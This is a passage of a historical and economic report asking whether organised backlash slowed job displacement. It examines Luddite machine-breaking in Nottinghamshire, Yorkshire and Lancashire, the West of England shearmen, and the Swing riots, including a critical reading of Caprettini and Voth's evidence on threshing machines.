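# Does backlash slow job displacement? Luddites, Swing rioters, the China trade shock, the Hollywood strikes and AI

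## How backlash could act as a brake, and how to tell whether it did

Some workers fight back when machines, imports or AI systems take over their work. Weavers have smashed looms, farm labourers have set fire to barns, factory towns have voted for tariffs, and screenwriters have walked out over chatbots. Historians and economists know a good deal about how displacement affected these workers, but less about whether their resistance slowed it.

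Displacement here means that workers lose jobs, hours or tasks to machines, imports or AI systems. Backlash is organised resistance to displacement or its cause. It can be sabotage, a strike, a vote, a law or a local veto, as when a town council refuses a building permit.

If backlash does slow displacement, the two form a balancing feedback loop, in which a change sets off a response that reduces that change. A thermostat works this way: when the room cools, it turns on the furnace, and the room warms up again. In the case of work, machines displace people, the people resist, and the next machines arrive more slowly or in smaller numbers. A strong loop would give an economy some protection against shedding workers faster than they could adjust. Whether such a loop exists matters more now because AI could in principle take over far more kinds of work than a loom could.

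In *Thinking in Systems*, an introduction to feedback, Donella Meadows explains that a feedback loop can fail because the information arrives too late or in the wrong place, or because the action it triggers is too weak. In her thermostat example, heat leaks out through the walls, so the room settles a little below the temperature on the dial. On a very cold night in a leaky house, the room gets colder even with the furnace at full power. Competition between employers counteracts backlash as the leak counteracts the furnace. In *The machine breakers*, an essay defending early British workers against the charge of blind fury, Hobsbawm (1952) argued that most employers bought new machines defensively, to escape the bankruptcy that threatened laggards. Every employer who mechanised gave the others a further reason to follow, and resistance had to hold against that pressure.

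Backlash can change only what happens next, since a strike comes after the dismissals that provoked it. The response lag is the time between the displacement and when the backlash begins to restrain it. Most jobs lost during the lag are gone for good unless the protesters get the machine itself removed.

### From lost work to slower adoption

Backlash slows job displacement only if five steps all occur. Displacement causes hardship, hardship becomes grievance, grievance becomes organised action, the action constrains employers or governments, and the constraint slows adoption of the technology. Each step can fail for a different reason.

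Displacement causes little hardship where workers can easily find other jobs, but those jobs also weaken backlash as a brake. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, workers who can leave ("exit") have less reason to protest ("voice"). Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, a survey of the English protests, describes how people around Blackburn and Bolton burned the first spinning jennies (hand-driven frames that spun several threads at once) in 1768 and 1769. The anger soon gave way to grudging acceptance because the growing cotton industry took on the people whom the jennies had put out of work. In *Rage against the Machines*, a statistical study of the riots of 1830, Caprettini and Voth (2020) found that the link between threshing machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in remote ones.

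Hardship also has to turn into anger at whatever is displacing workers. The silk weavers of Spitalfields in London rioted against new looms in 1675, against people who wore printed calicoes in 1719, and against immigrants who worked below the going rate in 1736. Hobsbawm is probably right that all three riots aimed to control the labour market, but only the 1675 riot could have slowed the spread of looms. Conversely, many of the men who broke machines had nothing against them. They were pressing wage claims, and the machines were valuable property within reach. Hobsbawm calls this "collective bargaining by riot".

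Aggrieved workers then have to organise, which they tend to do late. Hobsbawm points out that employers mostly brought in machines in good years, when work was plentiful and opposition had not yet formed. By the time a slump made people desperate, new workers were already running the machines in place of the old ones. The law could make organising even harder. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, a textbook account, Parliament had repealed many of the old rules on wages and apprenticeships by 1811 and had banned trade unions since 1799, which left direct action as the obvious outlet.

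Whether backlash constrains employers or governments depends on leverage, the power to hurt them by withholding work, votes or consent, or by causing disorder. Weavers in the west of England who broke into clothiers' houses and cut up cloth in 1726–27 got a collective agreement through Parliament that, according to Hobsbawm, gave them very much what they wanted. Framework knitters in and around Nottingham, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, destroyed some 300 frames belonging to a single hosier in the late 1770s, but were met by soldiers. Repression of that kind stops backlash from slowing displacement even after protesters have done all they could.

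Even a real constraint on machines may not save jobs, because the work can move elsewhere. Hobsbawm reports that fear of the weavers supposedly kept machines out of Norwich. Griffin describes the cloth trade of Essex and East Anglia, which includes Norwich, as almost completely out of work by 1816, after long competition from mechanised Yorkshire. If both accounts are right, the weavers kept machines out of Norwich, but the surrounding cloth trade lost its jobs anyway.

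### Four things that "it worked" can mean

People who argue about whether backlash works often have different results in mind. Suppose a trade employs 1,000 hand workers, and machines would displace 800 of them within ten years if nobody resisted.

A delay effect means that displacement reaches the same final level, but later than it would have. The machines still displace 800 workers, but take twenty years to do it. Something like this happened in Somerset, where, according to Griffin, protests in 1776 and 1781 kept spinning jennies out of widespread use until the late 1780s. Such a delay is valuable to a weaver of fifty-five, who may reach the end of his working life before the machine reaches his village. According to Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi argued more generally that the damage from an economic change depends on how fast it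 happens relative to how fast society can adapt.

A lasting reduction means that displacement settles at a lower level than it would have reached without the backlash, for example at 500 of the 1,000. This is much harder to establish than a delay, because the two look the same for the first few years. Hobsbawm wrote that the threshing machines of 1830 did not return on anything like the old scale, which suggests a lasting reduction. But according to Griffin, they were back in general use in many districts from the start of the 1840s, which would make it a delay of about ten years.

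Backlash can also win better terms for the people displaced, or for those who stay. All 800 jobs go on schedule, but the workers leave with severance pay, or the remaining 200 get a raise. Teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the difference with a cold room, where putting on sweaters does nothing to the temperature but a thermostat does. Severance pay is like the sweater. It may be exactly what the workers need, and even the better thing to fight for, but the machines still arrive on schedule. Expensive terms can change the pace in either direction, so their effect has to be checked. A large enough severance bill gives an employer a reason to hold off, while a higher wage for hand work gives him a reason to mechanise sooner.

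The last possibility is that backlash succeeds politically but has no effect on jobs. The clearest example is the tariffs that the United States put on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2024) found that people in regions more exposed to the import tariffs became more likely to vote to re-elect Donald Trump. In a later version of the paper, Autor and colleagues (2026) detected no increase in employment or earnings from the tariffs in the protected regions through 2023.

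### Compared with what?

The eventual spread of machines doesn't show whether backlash slowed it, though it is the most common argument against the brake. Factories would have ended up full of machines whether machine-breaking had no effect or delayed them by twenty years. Hobsbawm thought the Luddites' rapid defeat had led people to believe that machine-breaking never succeeded. He held that riots could not stop industrial capitalism as a whole but did hold up particular machines in particular places.

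To tell whether backlash slowed anything, we need to know what would have happened to adoption and jobs without it. Nobody can observe that, and guesses err in both directions.

Protesters may get credit for a delay that would have happened without them. New machines were often a poor investment for years because they were expensive and broke down, and many employers disliked them as much as their workers did. In Rossendale in Lancashire, merchants and woollen manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed any. If power looms then spread slowly in such a place, the cause might be the riots or the manufacturers' own reluctance. Hobsbawm admitted that he could not determine how much each contributed, though he credited the workers with taking the initiative. Relocation can also make riots look more effective than they were. If a historian finds fewer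 machines in a riotous district than in a quiet one nearby, the reason may only be that employers moved their machines to the quiet one.

The opposite mistake is to miss a brake that works through fear. In 1791 a farmer named Patterson installed a threshing machine in Wimbledon, then a country parish outside London, and offered to thresh his neighbours' grain with it. The labourers muttered threats, and people expected a fire. Griffin found no record of whether the fire came, and he notes that threats of this sort rarely reached the archive at all. The strongest deterrence may leave the least evidence. If a neighbour of Patterson's heard the threats and decided against buying a machine, his farm would have had no machine and no riot, and nothing about it would have looked like successful resistance.

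Another problem is that people riot against machines where there are machines, so a simple count would show the most machines in the most rebellious places and make resistance look counterproductive. Caprettini and Voth faced a related problem when they studied whether threshing machines caused riots, because they suspected that farmers who feared riots had avoided the machines. They therefore compared parishes by soil type. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay parishes had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were. Parishes on heavy and light soils had similar amounts of unrest before 1830, but in 1830–32 those on lighter soils, which had more machines, had clearly more riots.

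That is good evidence for the first half of the loop, from displacement to action. Testing the second half, from action to slower adoption, would similarly require something that made some places riot more but didn't affect whether a machine would be profitable there. A working-paper version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, claimed in its abstract that adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, but the published article's abstract omits that claim. Much of the argument about backlash rests on solid evidence that displacement makes people angry and much thinner evidence about what the anger achieved.

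### The four episodes

This report draws mainly on four episodes. The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who, from 1811 to about 1817, broke the knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms that let employers use fewer or cheaper workers. In the Swing riots of 1830–32, named after threatening letters signed "Swing", farm labourers, mostly in southern and eastern England, rose up after threshing machines took their winter work. The China trade shock was the rapid growth of Chinese exports from the 1990s, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the factory job losses it caused. The backlash came through elections and tariffs. In 2023 the unions of American film and television writers and actors went on strike against the studios, partly over the use of AI to draft scripts and copy performers, although most of the job losses they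 feared had not happened.

In the China case, workers lost jobs to imports rather than machines, but the loop starts in the same way, with people in particular places losing work to something cheaper. Polanyi, in *The Great Transformation* (1944), treated trade and "startling inventions" as two sources of the same kind of upheaval, to which different groups respond according to how it affects them. The China case also has local figures for both jobs and votes in a modern democracy, which the English riots lack. The parallel is imperfect. Trade ought to be easier to slow than a technology that domestic firms want to buy, because a government can tax imports at the border and the foreign workers who make them have no vote. But a foreign government can retaliate, as China did with its own tariffs, which could make trade harder to slow.

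Each episode has become the main evidence for a different view of backlash. People who think resistance fails point to the Luddites, whom the government put down by force while the machines went on spreading. Those who think it works cite the Swing riots, after which threshing machines stayed out of many districts for years. The China shock gives reason to think that political backlash comes after the jobs have gone and leads to policies that do not bring them back. The Hollywood strikes support the view that backlash sets the terms on which a technology is used but not the pace of change, since a union can win rules on pay and consent for its members while the technology keeps improving outside the contract.

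## The view that resistance fails: the Luddites

The Luddites are the standard example of workers who fought machines and lost. Horn (2005) writes in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* that the economic historian Joel Mokyr has portrayed the machine-breaking of the period as a last-ditch effort with little chance of success. Many people thought so at the time. In February 1817, cloth finishers from the Leeds area petitioned the House of Commons to restrain the machines that were replacing them, and the reformer Henry Brougham answered that any such measure would be "as impolitic as it would be impracticable", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

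The radical journalist William Cobbett had explained a few months earlier why it would be impolitic. In "A Letter to the Luddites", which Griffin summarises, he argued that an employer who saves wages by using a machine spends the money on other things, and so pays wages elsewhere. If Cobbett was right, breaking machines would protect some jobs only by preventing others. But Hobsbawm points out that David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, thought workers had good reason to fear machinery. Brougham himself admitted that people who had lost their jobs to machines could not now find others.

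The argument that workers could not have stopped the machines rests mainly on competition. In October 1791 the merchants of Leeds met to discuss new machines for finishing woollen cloth. Their *Leeds Cloth Merchant Proclamation in Support of Machinery* (1791) reported that firms elsewhere in Yorkshire and in five other counties, including Wiltshire and Gloucestershire, had ordered many of the machines. The merchants wanted to stop those rivals from taking the town's trade. When firms compete like this, machine-breakers have to keep the machine out of every firm that serves the same customers, because a few well-defended mills that keep using it can take trade from the firms without it.

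E. P. Thompson, whose *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) did much to restore the Luddites' reputation, conceded that their crafts may have been dying. He objected to judging them only by what happened afterwards. The usual verdict also treats them as one movement, but workers in three trades attacked different machines under the name of the mythical Ned Ludd, with different results.

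Workers in all three trades rose up during the same slump. Britain's blockade of Napoleon's ports had provoked the United States into closing its own ports to British ships, and after two poor harvests food prices rose as work disappeared. The slump makes it harder to estimate what the Luddites achieved, because manufacturers with unsold cloth had less money to spend on machines but were also under more pressure to cut costs.

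### Nottinghamshire: the wide frame

Most framework knitters worked in the villages around Nottingham, making stockings and lace for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames by the week and owed the rent whether or not they had work.

The knitters most resented a new use of an old machine, the wide frame. As Randall explains in the chapter *‘Engines of Mischief’* (2006), hosiers had long used wide frames to make pantaloons without dispute, and the trouble began when some used them for stockings. A traditional stocking came off the frame as a tube. On a wide frame, the knitter made a flat sheet of fabric, which was then cut into stockings and sewn up at the back. These "cut-ups" took much less skill, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices. The wide frame displaced skilled men mainly by letting cheaper workers do their job, and the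 knitters also feared that shoddy stockings would ruin the trade's reputation.

They began with fairly mild sabotage. Early in 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without damaging them. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers would not compromise, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold smashed fifty or sixty frames. Two weeks later a meeting of Nottingham hosiers condemned the attacks but also recommended that the whole trade return to the old prices for properly made stockings.

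Randall thinks this agreement held over the summer. It broke down in the autumn, as trade worsened and hosiers used more wide frames. On the night of 10 November a band attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth in Bulwell. One attacker died in the gunfire, but the rest got in and broke all the wide frames, leaving the standard ones alone. That month the hosiers agreed to move their prices closer to what the men wanted, and some makers of plain silk stockings added sixpence a pair for black silk. The knitters published an address that thanked and named the firms that had signed. Randall takes the list as a promise that those firms' frames would be safe.

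This is what Hobsbawm meant by "collective bargaining by riot", and it suited the hosiery trade. He quotes an 1814 letter in which Nottingham's town clerk described a strike against a firm whose knitters mostly owned their frames, which left it vulnerable to a simple refusal to work. Most hosiers controlled their knitters by renting frames to them, and the clerk thought that destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce these hosiers. Strike-breakers also could not use broken frames, which mattered because the strikers had no savings and lived scattered across many villages. Workers in other trades had won a good deal this way. Hobsbawm reports that Northumberland miners gained a sizeable wage rise after burning pithead machinery in the 1740s. After smashing machines again in 1765, they won the right to choose their employer when their yearly contract ended.

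The Nottinghamshire gains didn't last because hosiers who ignored the agreements could undercut those who kept them. Violence died down after more talks in early December, then resumed when it became clear that many hosiers would not pay. At the height of the attacks that winter, the Luddites destroyed nearly a hundred frames in a week. In the spring of 1812, the knitters collected over 10,000 signatures within days and asked Parliament for a law to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected their bill in July.

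All this slowed the wide frame very little, as far as anyone can tell. Horn puts the damage in the main outbreak at about 1,000 frames out of 25,000, or 4 percent, with a few hundred more in later outbreaks up to early 1817. The March agreement may even have encouraged cut-ups, because it raised the price hosiers paid for knitting a proper stocking and so gave them more reason to switch to cheap ones.

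### Yorkshire: gig mills and shearing frames

Croppers finished woollen cloth by raising the nap, its fuzzy surface, and then cutting it level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill was a machine that raised the nap, and the shearing frame was one that worked the shears, so together they could replace nearly everything a cropper did.

The Leeds merchants had declared their support for finishing machinery in 1791 and believed that their competitors were buying it. Yet according to the croppers' petition of 1817, Yorkshire in 1806 had only five gig mills and no more than 100 pairs of machine-driven shears. The early machines may have been poor. But the croppers also had one of the strongest craft unions outside London, and Randall attributes the slow uptake of shearing frames at least partly to fear of what these workers would do.

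The croppers also hoped Parliament would enforce a Tudor statute that banned gig mills. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, says that a parliamentary committee in 1806 looked mainly at the quality of the cloth, decided that machines did the work at least as well as hands, and declined to support the ban. Parliament repealed the old regulations in 1809, and from that year more mill owners installed shearing frames. In the slump that followed, small workshops that finished cloth by hand could not match the mills' prices, and some of their owners reluctantly bought frames too.

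Those small owners were the Luddites' first targets. From 22 February 1812, bands of armed men with blackened faces went round the villages near Huddersfield smashing shearing frames. They worked fast and in military order, with a leader who called the roll by number. A dresser named James Brook had already dismantled his new frame out of fear, but the Luddites broke it anyway and left his ordinary shears untouched. By early April, most small masters who had bought frames had either taken them down or had them smashed. According to Randall, the masters made no attempt to put them back.

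So machine-breaking worked in the small workshops, at least for a while. The large mills were much harder to attack. On 9 April about 300 men wrecked the machinery at Joseph Foster's mill near Wakefield, but no Luddites had struck there before and the owner may have been complacent. Three days later they attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, where Cartwright had built a breastwork of flagstones behind the windows and kept soldiers inside every night. The attackers nearly got through the doors with axes before they withdrew, leaving behind two mortally wounded men. Some croppers then tried to kill mill owners. They shot at Cartwright and missed, and at the end of April they killed William Horsfall on his way home from market.

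Killing Horsfall did not solve the croppers' problem. Randall explains that competition from the frames still running in the big mills would keep pushing small masters to buy machines again or lose their trade. This is the strongest form of the competition argument, and the petition of 1817 largely supports it. By then Yorkshire had 72 gig mills and 1,462 pairs of machine-driven shears, in each case more than fourteen times as many as eleven years earlier. Of the 3,378 croppers covered by the petition, 1,170 had no work, 1,445 had some, and 763 had full employment. The partly employed earned five to ten shillings a week on average.

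The croppers compiled these figures to win Parliament's sympathy, so they had a motive to exaggerate the harm. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars also caused some of the unemployment. Their claim that machines finished cloth neither better nor more cheaply is hard to believe, since mill owners kept paying large sums for them. The growth in machine numbers is more credible, but it spans 1806 to 1817 with no count from 1812, so installation could have stalled for a year or two after the attacks and then caught up.

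### Lancashire: the power loom

Weaving was the last big step in making cotton cloth that people still did by hand. Edmund Cartwright had invented a power loom around 1787, but it did not work well. A Manchester firm tried an improved version in 1791, but its factory burned down in suspicious circumstances. By 1811 a better loom could weave coarse calico, a plain cotton cloth, at a profit, and larger manufacturers began installing it in factories. Hand weavers, whose piece rates were already falling, could see it taking over their trade.

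After failing to negotiate limits on the looms, they attacked the machines in far larger crowds than the croppers had, often in daylight and alongside people rioting over food prices. On 14 April 1812 more than 3,000 people broke into a mill at Edgley, near Stockport, destroyed the looms and cut up the cloth on them. Six days later another crowd attacked Daniel Burton's mill at Middleton, whose defenders killed five people. The crowd came back the next day with armed miners and destroyed Burton's house, but not his mill. The firm soon announced that it would stop using its power looms, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses. On 24 April soldiers rode to a mill at Westhoughton after a warning, found no rioters and left. The rioters then burned the mill, with about 170 looms inside.

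A few firms had therefore lost or given up their looms. Randall concludes that the weavers won no concessions on the machine, and there is no sign of a lasting check in the national figures. Edward Baines, a contemporary historian of the cotton trade, put the number of power looms in Britain at about 2,400 in 1813, 14,000 in 1820, 55,000 in 1829 and 100,000 in 1833. By 1850 there were about 250,000. The fire at Westhoughton destroyed perhaps one in fifteen of the country's power looms, yet the total grew about sixfold over the rest of the decade.

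The weavers tried again in 1826, in another slump. They attacked 21 Lancashire factories and smashed 1,000 looms worth £30,000, in a wave that Horn describes as more extensive than that of 1811–12. The loss was serious for the owners, but it was only a few percent of the looms in use. By Baines's figures, the number of looms grew by about 15 percent a year both from 1820 to 1829 and from 1829 to 1833. Growth could have paused for a few months without showing in those averages, but hardly for several years.

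Hand weaving survived for a long time, but not because resistance kept power looms out. The statistician George Wood estimated that Britain had roughly 200,000 cotton hand weavers around 1810, about 240,000 through the 1820s, and a little over 40,000 by 1850. Their numbers held up in the 1820s even though the stock of power looms quadrupled. A more likely explanation is that demand for cloth was growing fast enough to support both hand weavers and power looms, with the weavers accepting very low pay. Weavers had fought the power loom when there were still few of them, which should have been the best time to stop it. Large-scale loom-breaking was over by the 1830s and 1840s, when most of the jobs disappeared.

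### Soldiers and the gallows

The machines made production cheaper, but in the spring of 1812 they also needed a great many soldiers to protect them. Without those soldiers, the Luddites might have got further.

In 1788 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony), but by 1812 everyone agreed that the law had failed. In February 1812 the government proposed the death penalty. Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords. George Coldham, the Nottingham town clerk who was helping to hunt the Luddites, also opposed it, because his informants had told him that they would stop talking if their evidence could get a man hanged. The Frame Breaking Act became law by early March, and Randall judges that it was as useless for prosecutions as the old law. The men convicted at Nottingham that month had committed their offences before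 it passed, so the court transported them under the 1788 Act. But the threat of hanging, together with more troops, brought an uneasy quiet to the Midlands.

The army probably mattered more than the statute. Hobsbawm gives the usual figure of 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall cites an estimate that the available force, including local militia, may have reached 35,000. General Maitland, who commanded in the north, marched about 7,000 men through Manchester over three days to intimidate the population. A special detachment hid in the hills by day and hunted Luddites at night, while magistrates ran spies and had suspects dragged out of bed.

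By the end of April 1812, machine-breaking had largely stopped in all three regions. Many of the remaining Luddites turned to stealing weapons and, in the north, to plotting against the government. In January 1813, a special court at York sent seventeen men to the gallows, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The hangings helped end the movement, but they came too late to explain why attacks on machines had faded the previous spring. Soldiers and fortified mills explain that decline much better.

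This weakens the claim that the Luddites were bound to fail. Croppers cleared most small workshops of shearing frames in six weeks and came close to breaking into Rawfolds. Against a less determined government, they might also have shut down several large mills. Horn argues that French machine-breakers, who faced a weaker state, discouraged far more employers. But force alone could not have protected the croppers indefinitely unless croppers everywhere had kept the frames out, because cloth from any mechanised district could undersell theirs.

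### A longer delay in the West of England

Workers resisted finishing machinery most successfully in the West of England, ten years before the Luddites. The shearmen of Wiltshire did the same work as the Yorkshire croppers and swore the same union oath. In April 1802 two clothiers (cloth manufacturers) in Warminster introduced gig mills, and the shearmen went on strike. Over the next few months they burned mills, barns and hayricks, cut down clothiers' trees and destroyed loads of cloth.

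At Staverton the strike backfired. The mill's owner, John Jones, responded by installing shearing frames, and armed guards kept the shearmen from doing more than breaking his windows. Most clothiers were more cautious. Griffin, drawing on Randall's research, reports that many gig mills went out of use and that, apart from the keenest innovators, clothiers did not adopt gig mills or shearing frames for several years. The delay had ended in at least some places by 1812, when a Gloucestershire clothier received a letter signed "E. LUD" that threatened to burn every building with a shearing frame in it. (The author turned out to be a fifteen-year-old employee.)

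Randall's work also helps explain why the West resisted some machines that Yorkshire accepted. One was the scribbling engine, which combed out wool before spinning. In Yorkshire the men in a small clothier's workshop scribbled wool as one of several jobs, so the engine still left them with work, and they accepted it after some early opposition in the 1780s. Scribblers in the West did no other work, and they fought the engine fiercely from 1791. Somerset's resistance to the spinning jenny had followed a similar course.

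In scribbling and spinning, resistance probably both protected western workers and lost some of their trade to Yorkshire. It kept some people in work for years, while Yorkshire clothiers who used the machines could make yarn more cheaply. How much trade moved for that reason is uncertain, because Yorkshire had been gaining on the West for most of the eighteenth century, starting well before these machines existed.

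In finishing, by contrast, Yorkshire still had only five gig mills in 1806, so Wiltshire's shearmen can't have lost much work to mechanised finishing there in the years just after 1802. The delay protected them partly because the Yorkshire croppers were resisting too. Joint resistance was the best answer workers found to competition between districts, but it stopped working when Yorkshire's mills began to install finishing machines in large numbers after 1809.

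### How much slowing, and how sure

It is fairly certain that resistance delayed the spread of gig mills and shearing frames in Yorkshire, but any figure for the delay is little better than a guess. Around five years is plausible, and it could have been ten if the machines of the 1790s were as good as the Leeds merchants believed. Most of the delay came before 1812, from the croppers' union, the threat of violence and the old law. The Luddite attacks themselves probably added a year or two in the small workshops and almost nothing in the large mills. By 1817 the machines had spread so far that a lasting reduction looks very unlikely.

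Clothiers in the West of England probably adopted finishing machines three to eight years later than they would have without the violence of 1802. This is the best-supported of the four delays, although the evidence is historians' reading of local records, not a count of machines.

The Nottinghamshire knitters probably delayed the spread of the wide frame by a few months, and possibly not at all. This estimate is very uncertain because there are no figures for the number of wide frames over time to check it against. The knitters certainly won better pay for a time, which was the main goal for many of them.

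Lancashire's weavers delayed the power loom at particular firms, and in at least one case stopped it permanently, but they delayed its spread across the industry by less than a year. That estimate is fairly secure because the number of looms grew quickly after both waves of attacks.

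## The view that resistance works: the Swing riots

Farm labourers seemed even less likely than the Luddites to succeed against machinery. They were among the poorest workers in England, lived scattered over thousands of parishes, and had nothing like the croppers' union. Yet Hobsbawm judged that their machine-breaking in 1830 seemed "the most effective of all", and admitted the paradox. He thought the labourers had probably destroyed most of the threshing machines in the areas where they rioted. The Nottinghamshire Luddites, by comparison, broke about 4 percent of the frames in their trade.

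### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing means beating grain out of its husks. Labourers did it with a flail, a long stick with a shorter one hinged to the end. The work was dusty and monotonous, but it came in winter, when farms had little other work. Caprettini and Voth cite an estimate that threshing supplied up to half of a rural labourer's winter income before threshing machines arrived. They also quote a Canterbury landowner who described a parish without machines, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

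Andrew Meikle, a Scottish millwright, invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Using farm surveys from the period, Caprettini and Voth estimated that a worker could thresh about five times as much wheat with a horse-driven machine as with a flail, and about ten times as much with a water-driven one. They had figures for only 24 horse-driven machines and three water-driven ones. The machine created no skilled jobs for the men it displaced. Horses turned it, and farmers often hired women and boys to feed it because they were cheaper.

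The threshing machine's high price slowed its adoption at first. In *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880* (1972), Collins ranks it as the most expensive farm equipment of the century after the steam plough. Adoption picked up after 1810, as the machines became cheaper and more reliable.

Farmers also had to think about the Poor Law, under which each parish supported its own poor from a local tax. A farmer who bought a machine saved on wages, but the parish then had to support the men he no longer hired. According to Collins, some parish authorities subsidized farmers to keep using the flail.

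### The autumn of 1830

Labourers in East Anglia had already smashed threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822, when they destroyed or dismantled at least twenty in four days near Diss in Norfolk. Griffin notes that threshers nevertheless became considerably more common between the two outbreaks. Some farmers also had reason to dislike the machines, because only the larger farms could easily afford one. In 1822 a farmer named Goose bribed labourers to break a machine at Ditchingham.

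The riots of 1830 began in the Elham Valley in Kent, where a gang of a little over twenty men broke a machine on 24 August. They had first warned local farmers to stop using their threshers, and they attacked those who refused. The magistrates did not meet to discuss the attacks until 22 September. The court gave the first machine-breakers it tried four days in gaol, although the law allowed seven years' transportation. The sentence was light partly because the magistrates feared reprisals. Labourers elsewhere in Kent took the sentence as a vindication and started breaking machines too.

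By late November the riots had spread through Sussex, Hampshire, Berkshire and Wiltshire. In Wiltshire, nearly all the collective protest took place within a week. Crowds went from farm to farm breaking threshing machines and often asked the farmers to pay them for doing so. They also demanded higher wages and better poor relief. Other protesters set fires at night or sent threatening letters. In Hampshire, rioters wrecked two machine works as well as the machines on the farms.

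Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties over the two years of unrest, and attacks on 514 threshing machines between August and December 1830 alone. Randall recounts that Hobsbawm and George Rudé, in *Captain Swing* (1969), criticised earlier historians for underestimating the extent of the movement. Later researchers have more than doubled the book's list of 1,475 incidents.

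Many people in authority gave way. Hobsbawm quotes a magistrates' clerk in Hindon, Wiltshire, who reported that farmers were putting their machines outside to be destroyed before the mob had reached them. So many magistrates advised farmers to give up threshers that Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, sent the magistrates a sharp circular in which he insisted that the law protected machines like any other property.

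The government then put the riots down with troops, special constables and mass trials. Caprettini and Voth count 252 death sentences. Griffin counts 227 at the special courts set up in five southern counties, so the higher figure probably includes other courts. The authorities executed 19 people and transported 505. The punishment was harsh, but most of it fell on people who had already broken the machines.

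### Which parishes rioted

Nobody took a census of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth looked for them in newspapers. They searched almost 119,000 issues of 60 regional papers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". Most of the useful results were advertisements for farms for rent or sale that listed a thresher among the equipment. A few came from manufacturers who named their customers. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes and added machines described in the county farm surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes where they found a machine and in 13.6 percent of the others.

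The count of threshing machines is based on advertisements and misses most of them. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertised one. Many parishes that seem to have had no machines must therefore have had some, so the true difference in riot rates between parishes with and without machines is probably larger than the recorded one.

Something else, such as a large number of poor labourers, might have led to both machines and riots, so a difference in riot rates doesn't show that machines caused riots. To get round this, Caprettini and Voth compare soils. They use heavy clay, which was poor for wheat, as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects riots only by changing the number of machines.

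Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. If heavy soil prevented riots only by keeping machines out, the difference in machines explains the whole difference in riots. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 then gives about 6.4 riots for each machine.

That number is too high to take literally. If newspapers recorded only about one machine in nine, as the attacks suggest, the effect per actual machine was less than one riot. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Clay parishes resembled the rest in population density, occupations, spending on the poor and earlier unrest, so it is hard to see what else would have made them so much quieter in 1830. In their 2019 working paper, Caprettini and Voth calculated that the result would remain statistically significant unless clay produced about three quarters of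 the effect through something other than machines.

Common land, like nearby factory work, went with a weaker link between machines and riots. Where landowners had enclosed more of the commons, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep, the link was about three times as strong as elsewhere. The soil method does not work well in smaller groups of parishes, so this result and the weaker link near manufacturing towns are correlations, which Caprettini and Voth call only suggestive.

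### Whether the riots kept machines out

The 2019 working paper also has the only statistical estimate of how the riots affected the adoption of machines. Caprettini and Voth collected advertisements for threshing and mowing machines from eight years between 1832 and 1853, and measured how far each parish lay from the nearest machine that rioters had broken. A parish at an average distance later adopted 42 percent more of these machines than a parish where riots had occurred. It also had a third more inventors, judging by patents from the decade after the riots.

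If the machinery result is right, it is the best evidence in the English record that backlash slowed a technology. But Caprettini and Voth left both results out of their 2020 article. They may have cut them for length, or because reviewers had doubts.

The biggest weakness is that the soil method can't isolate the riots' effect on later use of threshers. Farmers on light soil grew more wheat both before and after the riots, so they had more use for threshers whether or not anyone had rioted nearby. Caprettini and Voth had to rely instead on distance from a broken machine, which is not random. The spread of the riots might offer a better test, because parishes close to Elham were more likely to riot even after allowing for their other characteristics, but the working paper uses distance from Elham only as a control.

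The resulting bias could understate or overstate the riots' effect. Farmers in places with broken machines had mostly bought them because threshers were useful there. We would expect them to have bought more machines in later years too, but they had fewer, which suggests that the riots had a real effect. But riots were also common where there were more labourers than jobs, and a thresher may not have been worth buying there. Caprettini and Voth allowed for earlier machines, population density and the share of people working in agriculture, but not for wages or unemployment.

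They also limited the machinery comparison to parishes within 35 km of an attack, to leave out regions that grew little wheat. This makes sense, but it means comparing parishes that had riots with nearby ones where farmers had heard about the same fires. If those farmers also held off buying machines, the 42 percent figure underestimates the riots' effect. If manufacturers instead sold more machines to these quieter parishes, the figure exaggerates how much the riots reduced the total number of machines.

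The estimate is based on only about 400 recorded machines across the 6,500 parishes compared, so a difference of 42 percent comes to roughly two machines per hundred parishes. Without controls, the estimate is about half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Advertisements may also have become a worse guide to who owned machines. After 1830, a farmer who advertised that he had a thresher risked arson. Some farmers may have hired travelling machines, like one that reached Handsworth, near Sheffield, in 1829, and these would not appear in an advertisement for a farm. Either change would make riot areas seem to use fewer machines than they did.

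Even if the 42 percent is exactly right, it does not show how long the effect lasted. If the advertisements were spread evenly over the period, riot parishes could have had no machines for about seven years and then caught up completely, or they could have had 30 percent fewer machines throughout. A delay and what might be a lasting reduction would thus produce the same total, so the working paper's claim that adoption slowed "for decades" goes further than this evidence allows.

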